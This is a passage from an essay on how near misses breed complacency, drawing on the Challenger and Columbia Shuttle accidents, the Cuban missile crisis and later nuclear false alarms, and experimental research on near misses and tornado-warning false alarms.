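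Thiokol then squeezed O-ring material between metal plates and separated them at roughly the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

A flight in April 1985 came closer to disaster. The primary ring in one nozzle joint never sealed. Gas burned 0.171 inches into it, nearly twice the predicted maximum, and then eroded the secondary ring, which held. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on flights until managers had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for the next six flights, reasoning that the old leak check had missed a bad seal and that a check at higher pressure would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested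 to him that such a large error in the nozzle analysis should have made him suspect the field joint analysis too.

Boisjoly reached the same conclusion as Ride at the time. In July 1985 he wrote to Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Thiokol set up a task force to find a new design. In August the company told NASA headquarters that the field joint's poor backup was the most critical problem, but that flights could safely continue in the meantime. By October the task force was complaining that the company was holding up its work, and one member began a report with "HELP!"

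### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's engineers recommended in a teleconference that evening against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown. They were applying the managers' own standard to temperature, since Mulloy had justified earlier waivers by checking that damage stayed within past experience.

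George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the contractor's recommendation not to launch, though he would not go against it. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring at 75°F. When Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Thiokol's people left the line to talk among themselves, and one executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching.

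Lund said afterwards that he had always had to prove to Marshall that the boosters were ready. That night he was instead trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. Nobody had invited a safety representative, and Marshall's managers did not tell the senior officials in charge of the launch about the dispute.

### What the flight record could have told NASA

During the teleconference, the managers looked at temperature only for flights with damaged seals. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. Like an investigator who studies only accidents, they had left out the cases without damage, so they could not compare how often damage occurred at different temperatures. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found field joint damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

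If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. The higher leak-check pressure doesn't account for the pattern, because the equivalent chance is still about 1 in 90 among the 15 flights after the pressure was raised.

In 1989, three statisticians published a fuller analysis of the 23 earlier launches for which data existed. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of ring damage changed with temperature, and combined this with an assessment of how such damage could lead to disaster. They put the probability of a catastrophic field joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's launch, and at 2% or more at 60°F. The first figure is uncertain because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer. If it is about right, Challenger was likely to survive, and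 managers could then have cited a successful launch at 31°F as experience.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of solid-fuel rockets was closer to the engineers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought that with special care the failure rate might fall a little below 1 in 100.

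The Shuttle's first 24 flights, all without a loss, did little to support the managers' estimate that the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight. If they were right, the chance of such a record was nearly 100%, but it was still 79% if the risk was 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. The record therefore favored the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1.

Feynman also objected to officials' claim that the rings had a safety factor of three. They based it on the January 1985 flight, when gas eroded a third of a ring's radius, and on tests in which a ring failed only when engineers cut away a full radius. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers meant the beam not to crack.

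The figure of 1 in 100,000 is weaker evidence of complacency than the launch decisions. NASA officials argued partly from the principle that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was necessarily very close to 1, and Feynman suspected they may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding. NASA had also long distrusted this kind of calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability: "Statistics don't count for anything."

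### Vaughan's mechanism

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of O-ring damage the normalization of deviance. It begins when equipment doesn't perform as designed and engineers treat this as a warning. They investigate, conclude that the equipment can tolerate the damage, and recommend flying. Managers approve, which sets a precedent. When the damage recurs, engineers compare it with the previous case instead of the original design, so it looks normal. If the damage is somewhat worse but the flight returns safely, they raise the limit on acceptable damage. Eventually anyone who wants to stop a launch has to show why this flight differs from all the earlier ones that came back safely.

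None of this requires anyone to break a rule. At NASA, erosion became acceptable through test data, formal reviews and signed waivers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies the idea to AI companies, stresses that in Vaughan's account the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely thought it safe. Vaughan rejected the alternative explanation, that managers knowingly traded safety for money or time.

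Marshall did break at least one rule when it failed to report the 1985 launch constraint to the next level of management, as NASA's procedures required. But NASA had formally accepted erosion more than a year earlier, so that breach cannot explain how the agency came to accept it.

### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the booster joint, moved control of the program to headquarters and created a new safety office, but the office lacked the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended. The Shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew.

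On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. According to a case study by NASA (2011), nobody noticed until staff reviewed the launch photographs the next day. Some engineers were worried, but managers decided the foam had not endangered the mission. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry and Columbia broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

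Like the eroded O-rings, the foam was a known problem that violated the original design requirements. Debris damaged Columbia on the Shuttle's first flight in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) cites engineers who said they would have had trouble clearing that flight for launch if they had known what the tank would shed. But Shuttles kept coming back, with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles. Staff repaired the damage, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance problem.

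Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the point where the tank joined the orbiter, which carried the crew. The board found that this ramp had lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, including Columbia's last. After the first loss, in 1983, NASA declared an In-Flight Anomaly, which required it to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Staff repaired the tiles and closed the case without correcting the cause of the foam loss. A loss in 1992 caused the largest area of tile damage in the Shuttle's history. One NASA office called that loss an accepted risk, and another said it was not a safety issue.

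In October 2002, a piece of about 240 cubic inches came off the same ramp and left a dent three inches deep near the base of a booster. The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended declaring another In-Flight Anomaly. NASA had done so for every earlier bipod loss it knew about, but this time the program's managers refused. They assigned an "action" instead, asking the tank's engineers to find the cause and propose a remedy. The engineers' answer was due in December, after the next launch, but managers later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. The board thought that if managers had treated the October strike as a more serious threat, they might have responded differently to the one in January, or might not have launched Columbia.

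The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the practices behind Challenger had returned to NASA before the Columbia accident, including too little concern about unexpected results and safety staff who stayed silent. One of the reforms made after Challenger had even become part of the problem. NASA had begun to label familiar anomalies "in-family" so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. The Board pointed out that foam then got less attention because it had come off so often before.

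### How strong the case is

In both cases NASA's staff gave earlier good outcomes as a reason to keep flying, and they wrote this down before the accidents. After the October 2002 strike, they reasoned that a large piece had done damage but nothing serious had followed. They were also more confident than the evidence justified, since they did not fully understand the erosion or the foam loss and had never tested what bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing. The shuttle cases are better evidence of complacency than Grey's confidence in conferences, because NASA's records show the change in what managers would accept.

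Good outcomes may not have been the only reason NASA accepted the damage. Before the Shuttle first flew, NASA and Thiokol had already kept a joint that Marshall's own engineers called unacceptable. By 2003 the program had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and its managers were under pressure to deliver part of the International Space Station by February 2004. But this pressure alone does not explain why they kept flying with foam loss. In the years before the Columbia accident, NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracks in a small metal part, because engineers could see how those faults might destroy a Shuttle. Managers under the same kind of pressure kept flying with foam loss because they believed it was harmless.

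Hindsight is a more serious problem. Feynman likened the launches to Russian roulette, and the Columbia board objected that a person playing it knows he may die. NASA's staff judged one launch at a time, and damage on one flight was often followed by several flights with none. This objection is much weaker for the O-rings, because Boisjoly's memo described the danger six months before the accident. The board found no similar record of growing alarm about foam. But in a chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell recalls that NASA's head of mission safety and some astronauts told her in 1988 that they were worried about the tiles, which foam could damage.

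Near misses also do not reassure everyone. The two bad flights of 1985 frightened Boisjoly and his colleagues, who had handled the blackened hardware and seen the test results, while senior officials had seen a one-page chart. The officials at the top were uninformed rather than complacent. They did not know about the launch constraint or the engineers' objections, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything. Complacency best describes the managers in between, who had most of the facts and still took the flights as proof that the seals could withstand the damage. Even Boisjoly had been willing to keep flying in warmer weather while the task force worked.

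It is also hard to say how often accepted damage leads to an accident. Feynman found a similar drift in the rules for cracked turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines. NASA first required engineers to test parts for twice as long as they would fly, but later allowed blades to run up to the time at which cracks had already appeared. No blade had broken, and all three engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The flight software also had a good record, but Feynman found no drift there. A separate team looked for faults in every change and treated any error as serious, although managers had begun to suggest that so much testing was no longer necessary.

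Columbia is not a fully independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she was scheduled to speak at one of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's hearings and the board used her term in its report.

Finally, normalization is compatible with the constant-chance explanation. Challenger's last launch was unusually dangerous because of the cold, but there is no clear sign that foam became more dangerous over the years. The pieces that broke off did not grow steadily larger, and the one that struck Columbia may have hit a vulnerable spot by chance. If so, Columbia's final flight carried about the same risk from foam as earlier ones, and complacency explains why NASA kept taking that risk for twenty years.

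## The Cuban missile crisis and later nuclear false alarms

The leaders who came through the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 seem to have become more careful, unlike NASA's managers, who accepted more damage as flights kept returning safely. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a direct line between their capitals and to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

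The crisis began when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On October 28 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw them in return for an American promise not to invade.

### What nearly went wrong

Kennedy had recently read a history of how the powers stumbled into war in 1914, and his brother Robert recalled that he was determined not to repeat their mistakes. The British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, did not send his nuclear bombers to their dispersal bases, having observed earlier that mobilization "had sometimes caused war." *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the research institute Chatham House, describes how much was still outside these leaders' control. British bomber crews remember sitting in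 their cockpits on October 27, ready to take off within five minutes, and nobody has established why they were there.

On the same day, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. American officials had told the Soviet government about the charges, but it had not passed this on to the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky. He could not reach his superiors, thought war might already have begun, and talked of firing back. B-59 carried a nuclear weapon that its officers could launch without further orders if three of them agreed. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait. Much of this account comes from another officer on board, whose recollections were published in 2002, so the details are uncertain.

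Also on October 27, Charles Maultsby, an American pilot collecting air samples near the North Pole in a U-2 spy plane, lost his way and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased him. The US Air Force sent two interceptors to escort him home. Because of the alert, they carried nuclear missiles, which a pilot could physically fire on his own. Kennedy reacted to the incident by saying, "there's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word." Khrushchev later complained to him that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

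Kennedy knew about Maultsby, and about a second U-2 that Soviet forces had shot down over Cuba that day. He did not know about B-59's torpedo, or that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons they might have used against the invasion his military advisers were urging. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, did not learn about those weapons until 1992. The crisis frightened the leaders of 1962, but less than the actual danger warranted.

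### Did fear produce the agreements of 1963?

The link is clearest for the hotline, because it fixed a problem that the crisis had exposed. One of Khrushchev's messages had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form, and Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance over the radio to save time. American officials had suggested a direct link before October 1962, but the two governments agreed to install one only in June 1963.

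The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Fear from the missile crisis explains less of this treaty. Negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958, largely because the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout. Kennedy hoped a ban would hinder China's effort to build a bomb, and Khrushchev was quarreling with China. Even after the crisis, the talks stalled for months over how many inspections to allow.

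Still, Kennedy raised the test ban in his letter to Khrushchev on October 28, the day the crisis ended. In a June 1963 speech, he warned against forcing an adversary to choose between "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war." Fear probably made the two leaders more willing to accept a limited ban that others had already proposed, but they might not have signed it without their other motives.

The agreements did not reduce the number of weapons or take any off alert. Some Soviet officials also drew a lesson much like Russia's after its retreat in 1909. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American long-range missile force, although part of that buildup had begun before the crisis.

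### Calibrated pressure and Vietnam

Many American officials concluded that they had won by increasing pressure gradually, starting with the blockade and holding air strikes in reserve, to give Khrushchev time to retreat. This account left out a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which Kennedy's inner circle hid for many years. Vice President Lyndon Johnson apparently did not know about the promise, so the account he took into the presidency was that pressure alone had worked. Grey had made a similar mistake when he credited his conference with a Russian retreat that came before it.

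H. R. McMaster, in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), argues that McNamara and his colleagues took their confidence from the missile crisis into the Vietnam War. From 1965 they bombed North Vietnam in gradual steps intended to persuade its leaders to give up. Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, later recalled that he and his colleagues had seen gradual force succeed over Cuba and expected the same result in Vietnam.

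Other historians doubt that confidence had much to do with it. In *Choosing War* (1999), Fredrik Logevall argues that Johnson and most of his advisers were privately pessimistic about winning and escalated because they feared that defeat would damage their credibility. Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War* (1992), considers the Korean War the more important precedent. An American advance toward the Chinese border had brought China into that war in 1950, which gave officials a reason unrelated to Cuba to bomb gradually. Vance's recollection is good evidence that some officials had Cuba in mind, but they might well have chosen the same policy anyway.

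### The neglect of luck

McNamara eventually concluded that both sides had "absolutely lucked out" over Cuba. Hatfield's *Luck in war* contrasts this with the view of Donald Rumsfeld, a later defense secretary, who credited the West's success in the Cold War to courage and resolve.

*The unbearable lightness of luck* (Benoît Pelopidas, 2017) argues that people are overconfident about controlling nuclear crises because they have failed to learn from past ones, and that this overconfidence is dangerous. Leaders who think they can stop a crisis whenever they like have less reason to avoid one. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) adds that scholars have failed to account for the role of luck, though political and military leaders have long acknowledged it.

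Pelopidas finds some sources of this overconfidence particularly acute in France. France had no operational nuclear force in 1962 and took no direct part in the crisis. It also refused to sign the test ban. That fits the idea that governments learn caution from crises that frighten them, but France was still developing its weapons and would have had reason to keep testing anyway.

Luck and safeguards are often hard to separate. The rules on B-59 required three officers to agree, which gave Arkhipov a say, but the squadron's other three submarines needed only the captain and the political officer to agree. In November 1962 Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, received a Western spy's emergency signal for an imminent Soviet attack. He guessed correctly that the Soviets had caught the spy and broken his code, so he did not pass on the warning, although his instructions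 required him to. Lewis and colleagues point out that people have several times prevented disaster by disobeying procedure. Those outcomes are not evidence that the procedures are safe.

A weakness of Pelopidas's argument is that nobody can rerun a crisis to measure how much luck affected the outcome. Savitsky might have calmed down without Arkhipov's help. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out and might have found one even after a nuclear explosion at sea.

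### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Later near misses were shorter, and most began with machines. In the United States, satellites and radars watched for missiles, and computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, passed their warnings to other command centers. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a false alarm in October 1979, when the Pentagon told a White House aide, William Odom, that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

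A much larger alarm followed on November 9, when NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software for testing the computers had somehow fed a simulated attack into the live display. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The alarm ended because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing.

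Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report on the incident to President Jimmy Carter. Brown said the incident caused him real concern and listed faults to fix. But he also drew "considerable reassurance" from it, because the staff had identified the false alarm in less than six minutes and the system had corrected its errors before they could cascade. The cover note, drafted for national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski to sign, summarized Brown's conclusion as "the system has been vindicated." This was a resilient reading, and it may have rested on an overly favorable account. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an attack was under way.

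Brown also told Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but officials refused for lack of funds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had also warned about the system. GAO later testified that nobody had acted effectively on its recommendations and that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the alarm. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in a memo that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me." The memo may never have reached the secretary of state.

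Seven months later, on June 3, 1980, the computers failed in a different way. One of them put twos in place of some of the zeros in its routine messages, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. According to the fact sheet Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Defense Department, bomber crews started their engines and the president's command post taxied into position for takeoff. The sensors again showed no launch, and commanders called off the alert. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the computers produced almost the same warning three days later and that some crews started their engines again.

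Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, though they could not make it fail again in tests. Brown, now more worried, called the situation "very serious" and told Carter to be prepared for another false alert from some unrelated fault. NORAD moved its testing to a separate computer, and the command centers kept a voice line open so officers could check warnings with one another. But GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found wider problems, including poor management and computers unsuited to the job. In 1985 GAO reported that NORAD had dealt with the causes of earlier false warnings, but that false warnings "have not stopped."

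NORAD did improve in one respect. It launched no fighters in June 1980, and Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wrote that warning failures after 1980 did not trigger alerts. But Blair also thought American planners had weakened an older safeguard in the late 1970s by adding the option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way.

### Two scares in 1983

On the night of September 25, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to alert his superiors at once so that they could retaliate within minutes. He doubted the report because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, and because the system could not detect the missiles' trails. He reported it as a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. The system had probably mistaken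 reflected sunlight for missile launches. The public learned of the incident only years later. A former Soviet commander said such alarms were frequent.

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which commanders practiced releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs that the West might attack under cover of an exercise. Robert McFarlane, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, thought relations were too tense for such a realistic drill, and planners dropped the president's part in it. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviets put aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany.

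Leonard Perroots, an American general, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert level of US forces, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be. The exercise ended on schedule and the tension eased. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of war. In a later review, described by the National Security Archive, the president's intelligence advisory board called the Soviet response "unparalleled in scale" and thought that Soviet commanders might have been seriously afraid of an attack.

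A similar misunderstanding occurred in 1995, when Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice never reached the operators, just as the American notice about depth charges had never reached B-59.

### Why organizations learned little

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, studied these alarms and the nuclear alerts of 1962 in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected organizations to learn poorly from near misses because officials want to avoid blame, units hide errors from one another, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. He found that the organizations tended to blame a cheap chip or the person who loaded the wrong tape, and to leave the system's design unchanged.

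One of Sagan's cases supports this well. On October 28, 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later, NORAD was still running tests on equipment connected to its live displays.

Sagan also argued that adding safeguards can create new ways to fail. NORAD constantly sent messages to check that its lines were working, and those messages caused the false alarms of June 1980. Similarly, NASA's leak check had blown holes in the putty that protected the seals.

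Brown replied that the backups worked every time. Whenever one computer reported an attack, separate sensors contradicted it within minutes, and no one launched a weapon. This is evidence that the probability of escalation was not very high. Officers who had seen many false alarms were also right to suspect that a new one was false, which fits Sandman's account of the workers and the tank. But the record is too short to show that the risk was low. The four most serious alarms came in November 1979, on two days in June 1980 and in September 1983. If each had carried a 10% chance of a launch, the chance of getting through all four without one would still have been about 66%.

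The American alarms also came in peacetime. Sagan pointed out that officers might have reacted more strongly if the warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The backups could only check American data. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good. Petrov had no independent sensor that could settle the question in time, so he relied mostly on his own judgment.

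Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. We cannot use the list to estimate how often such incidents occur, because governments have hidden many records, and the countries that release the most look the most accident-prone. The list also mixes different kinds of danger. Four of the 13 incidents come from the Cuban crisis and its immediate aftermath, and in another, during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israel's prime minister refused a proposal to prepare a nuclear demonstration. The list does show that close calls continued long after 1962, caused by faults that people had seen before.

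### Which incidents led to reform

Kennedy and Khrushchev lived with the danger for almost two weeks and would have had to give the orders for war themselves. The later false alarms lasted minutes and frightened duty officers and a few aides, while Carter read about them afterward. In November 1979, NORAD's officers thought from early on that the warning was probably false, and they told a senator that this was why they hadn't informed the president at the time.

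Publicity also helped. The whole world knew about Cuba, and reporters soon learned of the NORAD alarms, which led to a Senate inquiry and further audits, followed by technical repairs. By contrast, Petrov's superiors could keep his alarm secret. He later said they could not reward him without punishing the people responsible for the faulty system.

Neither the hotline nor the test ban required anyone to admit a mistake, but admitting that the warning system was unreliable would have been politically damaging. In late 1979 NATO was debating whether to put new American missiles in Europe, and the State Department feared that Moscow would use the November alarm to "cast doubt on the reliability of our nuclear control." When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that there should be no errors in such matters, the American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable."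 Washington had the same reason to say little to its allies about Able Archer, since some might have reconsidered accepting the missiles.

The Cuban missile crisis had all these advantages at once, so we can't tell from it which mattered most. Able Archer offers a hint, because the danger was secret and awkward to admit, yet it may still have influenced Reagan. He wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were afraid of the United States, and in January 1984 he gave a notably conciliatory speech. Some historians give the war scare much of the credit, while others point out that his advisers had begun planning a softer approach before the exercise. If the scare did change his mind, it did so without public pressure, because he had come to take the danger seriously himself.

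## What experiments on near misses found

Researchers can test on a small scale whether near misses make people complacent. They tell one group about a near miss, tell a second group nothing about it, and ask both to make the same decision. They can't test whether Grey would have acted sooner in July 1914 if the London conference had never happened.

### How people judge a lucky escape

Dillon and Tinsley of Georgetown University first asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Some learned that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, some that they had led to failure, and some that the mission had escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both higher than the one who failed.

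These ratings measure blame, so a participant could rate the manager highly and still want engineers to fix the fault. But in a real organization such ratings affect promotions, and a manager who isn't criticized after a near miss has less reason to investigate it.

Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments measured choices. Participants ran a simulated space mission, entering a rover's daily operations on a computer and consulting estimates of possible wheel damage. The students among them worked for payoffs, so their choices had small real consequences. In one experiment, the researchers gave everyone the same failure data but gave one group an extra paragraph describing a near miss. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option and felt the risk was lower.

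The control group in that experiment heard nothing about earlier outcomes, so the result shows that a near miss did not work as a warning. It does not show that a near miss reassured people more than an ordinary success would have. Together with the ratings, the result suggests that people put near misses and successes in the same category.

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examined household decisions rather than decisions about space missions. In the first study, people who read that a house had escaped damage by luck were less likely to buy flood insurance. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the near miss strongly affected their decisions even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

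Professional risk experts and the general public both took fewer precautions after a near miss, according to *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a Newswise press release on the research. Knowing about risk therefore did not seem to prevent complacency. The release says participants had "experienced" a near miss, but the researchers used written, hypothetical scenarios.

The evacuation study also bears on Sandman's point that workers who don't know how often tanks explode can reasonably learn from tanks that didn't. The researchers told participants the probability of damage, so they should have learned little more from an earlier lucky escape. Participants relaxed anyway, which is the best experimental evidence that near misses cause complacency and not just ordinary learning. It isn't conclusive, because participants might have doubted the stated probability. A foreign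 minister or a Shuttle manager rarely has a trustworthy estimate, so it could be reasonable for them to take some reassurance from a near miss, even where doing so would be a mistake in the experiment.

### Feeling safer at the same probability

Dillon and Tinsley propose an explanation that distinguishes statistical risk, which a person calculates, from perceived or "felt" risk. In their experiments, near misses lowered felt risk, but participants did not necessarily lower their estimates of the probability of failure. The researchers considered whether people were simply revising those estimates in light of new evidence, but if that were the whole explanation, the estimates should have fallen too.

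Dillon and Tinsley speculate that people work out statistical risk by following rules, while felt risk comes from associations in memory. On this account, someone who remembers a harmless storm would associate storms with safety, so the next one would feel less dangerous even if the forecast were identical.

In *Close encounters*, a later summary of the research, Dillon gives a slightly different account of what changes. Risk depends on how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and she thinks near misses mainly affect people's sense of the danger or the consequences. In another hurricane experiment, people who read about a harmless near miss became more optimistic in general, though no more inclined to take risks, and their optimism partly explained their weaker precautions.

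These explanations overlap, but a person could feel less afraid of a hurricane without imagining less damage from it or expecting life to go well in general. The researchers could randomly assign people to read about a near miss but not to feel a certain way, so the effect on choices is better established than the reason for it.

If the felt-risk account is right, asking officials for a probability would be a poor way to detect complacency. A committee could keep the same estimate for years while approving riskier plans, because the estimate no longer worried its members. This might have happened to the managers who classified O-ring failure as capable of destroying the Shuttle but kept approving launches, although several of them also believed the backup ring would work.

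### Near misses with visible harm

Some near misses are more alarming than others. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city leaves no visible damage there, but one that wrecks the house next door shows what could have happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin studied this difference in a 2012 paper, using decisions about evacuating a household before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and running a deep-water oil rig with a dangerous storm approaching. In all three, people became less careful when they interpreted a near miss as a sign of resilience, and interpreting it as a sign of vulnerability countered that effect. The pattern held among people with different amounts of real experience with such hazards.

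Sandman and the researchers differ on whether seeing a near miss as a sign of vulnerability adds caution or only restores it, but their accounts are easier to reconcile once it is clear which groups are being compared. Dillon predicts that people given information that emphasizes vulnerability will take more precautions than people reassured by information that emphasizes resilience, and they do. The hurricane experiment on optimism also included a group that read about no near miss. People who read about a harmless near miss protected themselves less than that group, and less than people who read about a near miss with obvious damage.

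In these results, people were least cautious after a harmless near miss, but the results don't clearly show that an alarming one made people more cautious than no information at all. Sandman's more pessimistic reading therefore fits the evidence at least as well.

If Sandman is right, Kennedy and Khrushchev were unusual in apparently becoming more careful after the Cuban missile crisis. This may be because they lived through the danger, while the participants in these experiments read about it for a few minutes.

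### Who finds a near miss reassuring

In the 2012 research, people were more likely to see a near miss as evidence of vulnerability when there were signs of harm. Real incidents seldom come with such clear cues, so people have to interpret them for themselves. In *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) studied how people do this and how their interpretation affects their sense of risk and their preparations. Behavior again differed with the interpretation, and people who thought the system had proved resilient prepared less.

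When people choose their own interpretation of a near miss, it is harder to tell whether that interpretation affects their decisions. An anxious person may be more likely both to see a near miss as a warning and to buy insurance, even if the first does not cause the second.

People do seem to differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a scale for measuring this tendency. Researchers tested 21 items on 298 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the ten that worked best. They also compared the scores with people's willingness to take risks and their sense of control over events, and concluded that the scale measured something separate from both.

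If the tendency lasts, the same incident could frighten one official and reassure another with the same information. The researchers call it a psychological trait, but they would need to test the same people again over months or years to show that it lasts. The tendency also would not explain every disagreement. Boisjoly and the managers at Marshall read the Shuttle's flight record differently, but Boisjoly had also handled the burned seals.

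### Repeated false alarms

Weather forecasters worry about a related problem called the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to warnings if most of them prove false. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. Many of the storms behind these false alarms could have produced a tornado, so they were closer to near misses than NORAD's computer errors were.

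The strongest evidence for the effect comes from tornado deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and warning time. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

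Casualty counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. To reduce false alarms, forecasters have since begun to require stronger evidence before they issue a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the paper that he still saw merit in reducing false alarms.

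For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in areas affected by 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event. In 804 completed interviews, they asked people what they had actually done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking some action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing by about 39%.

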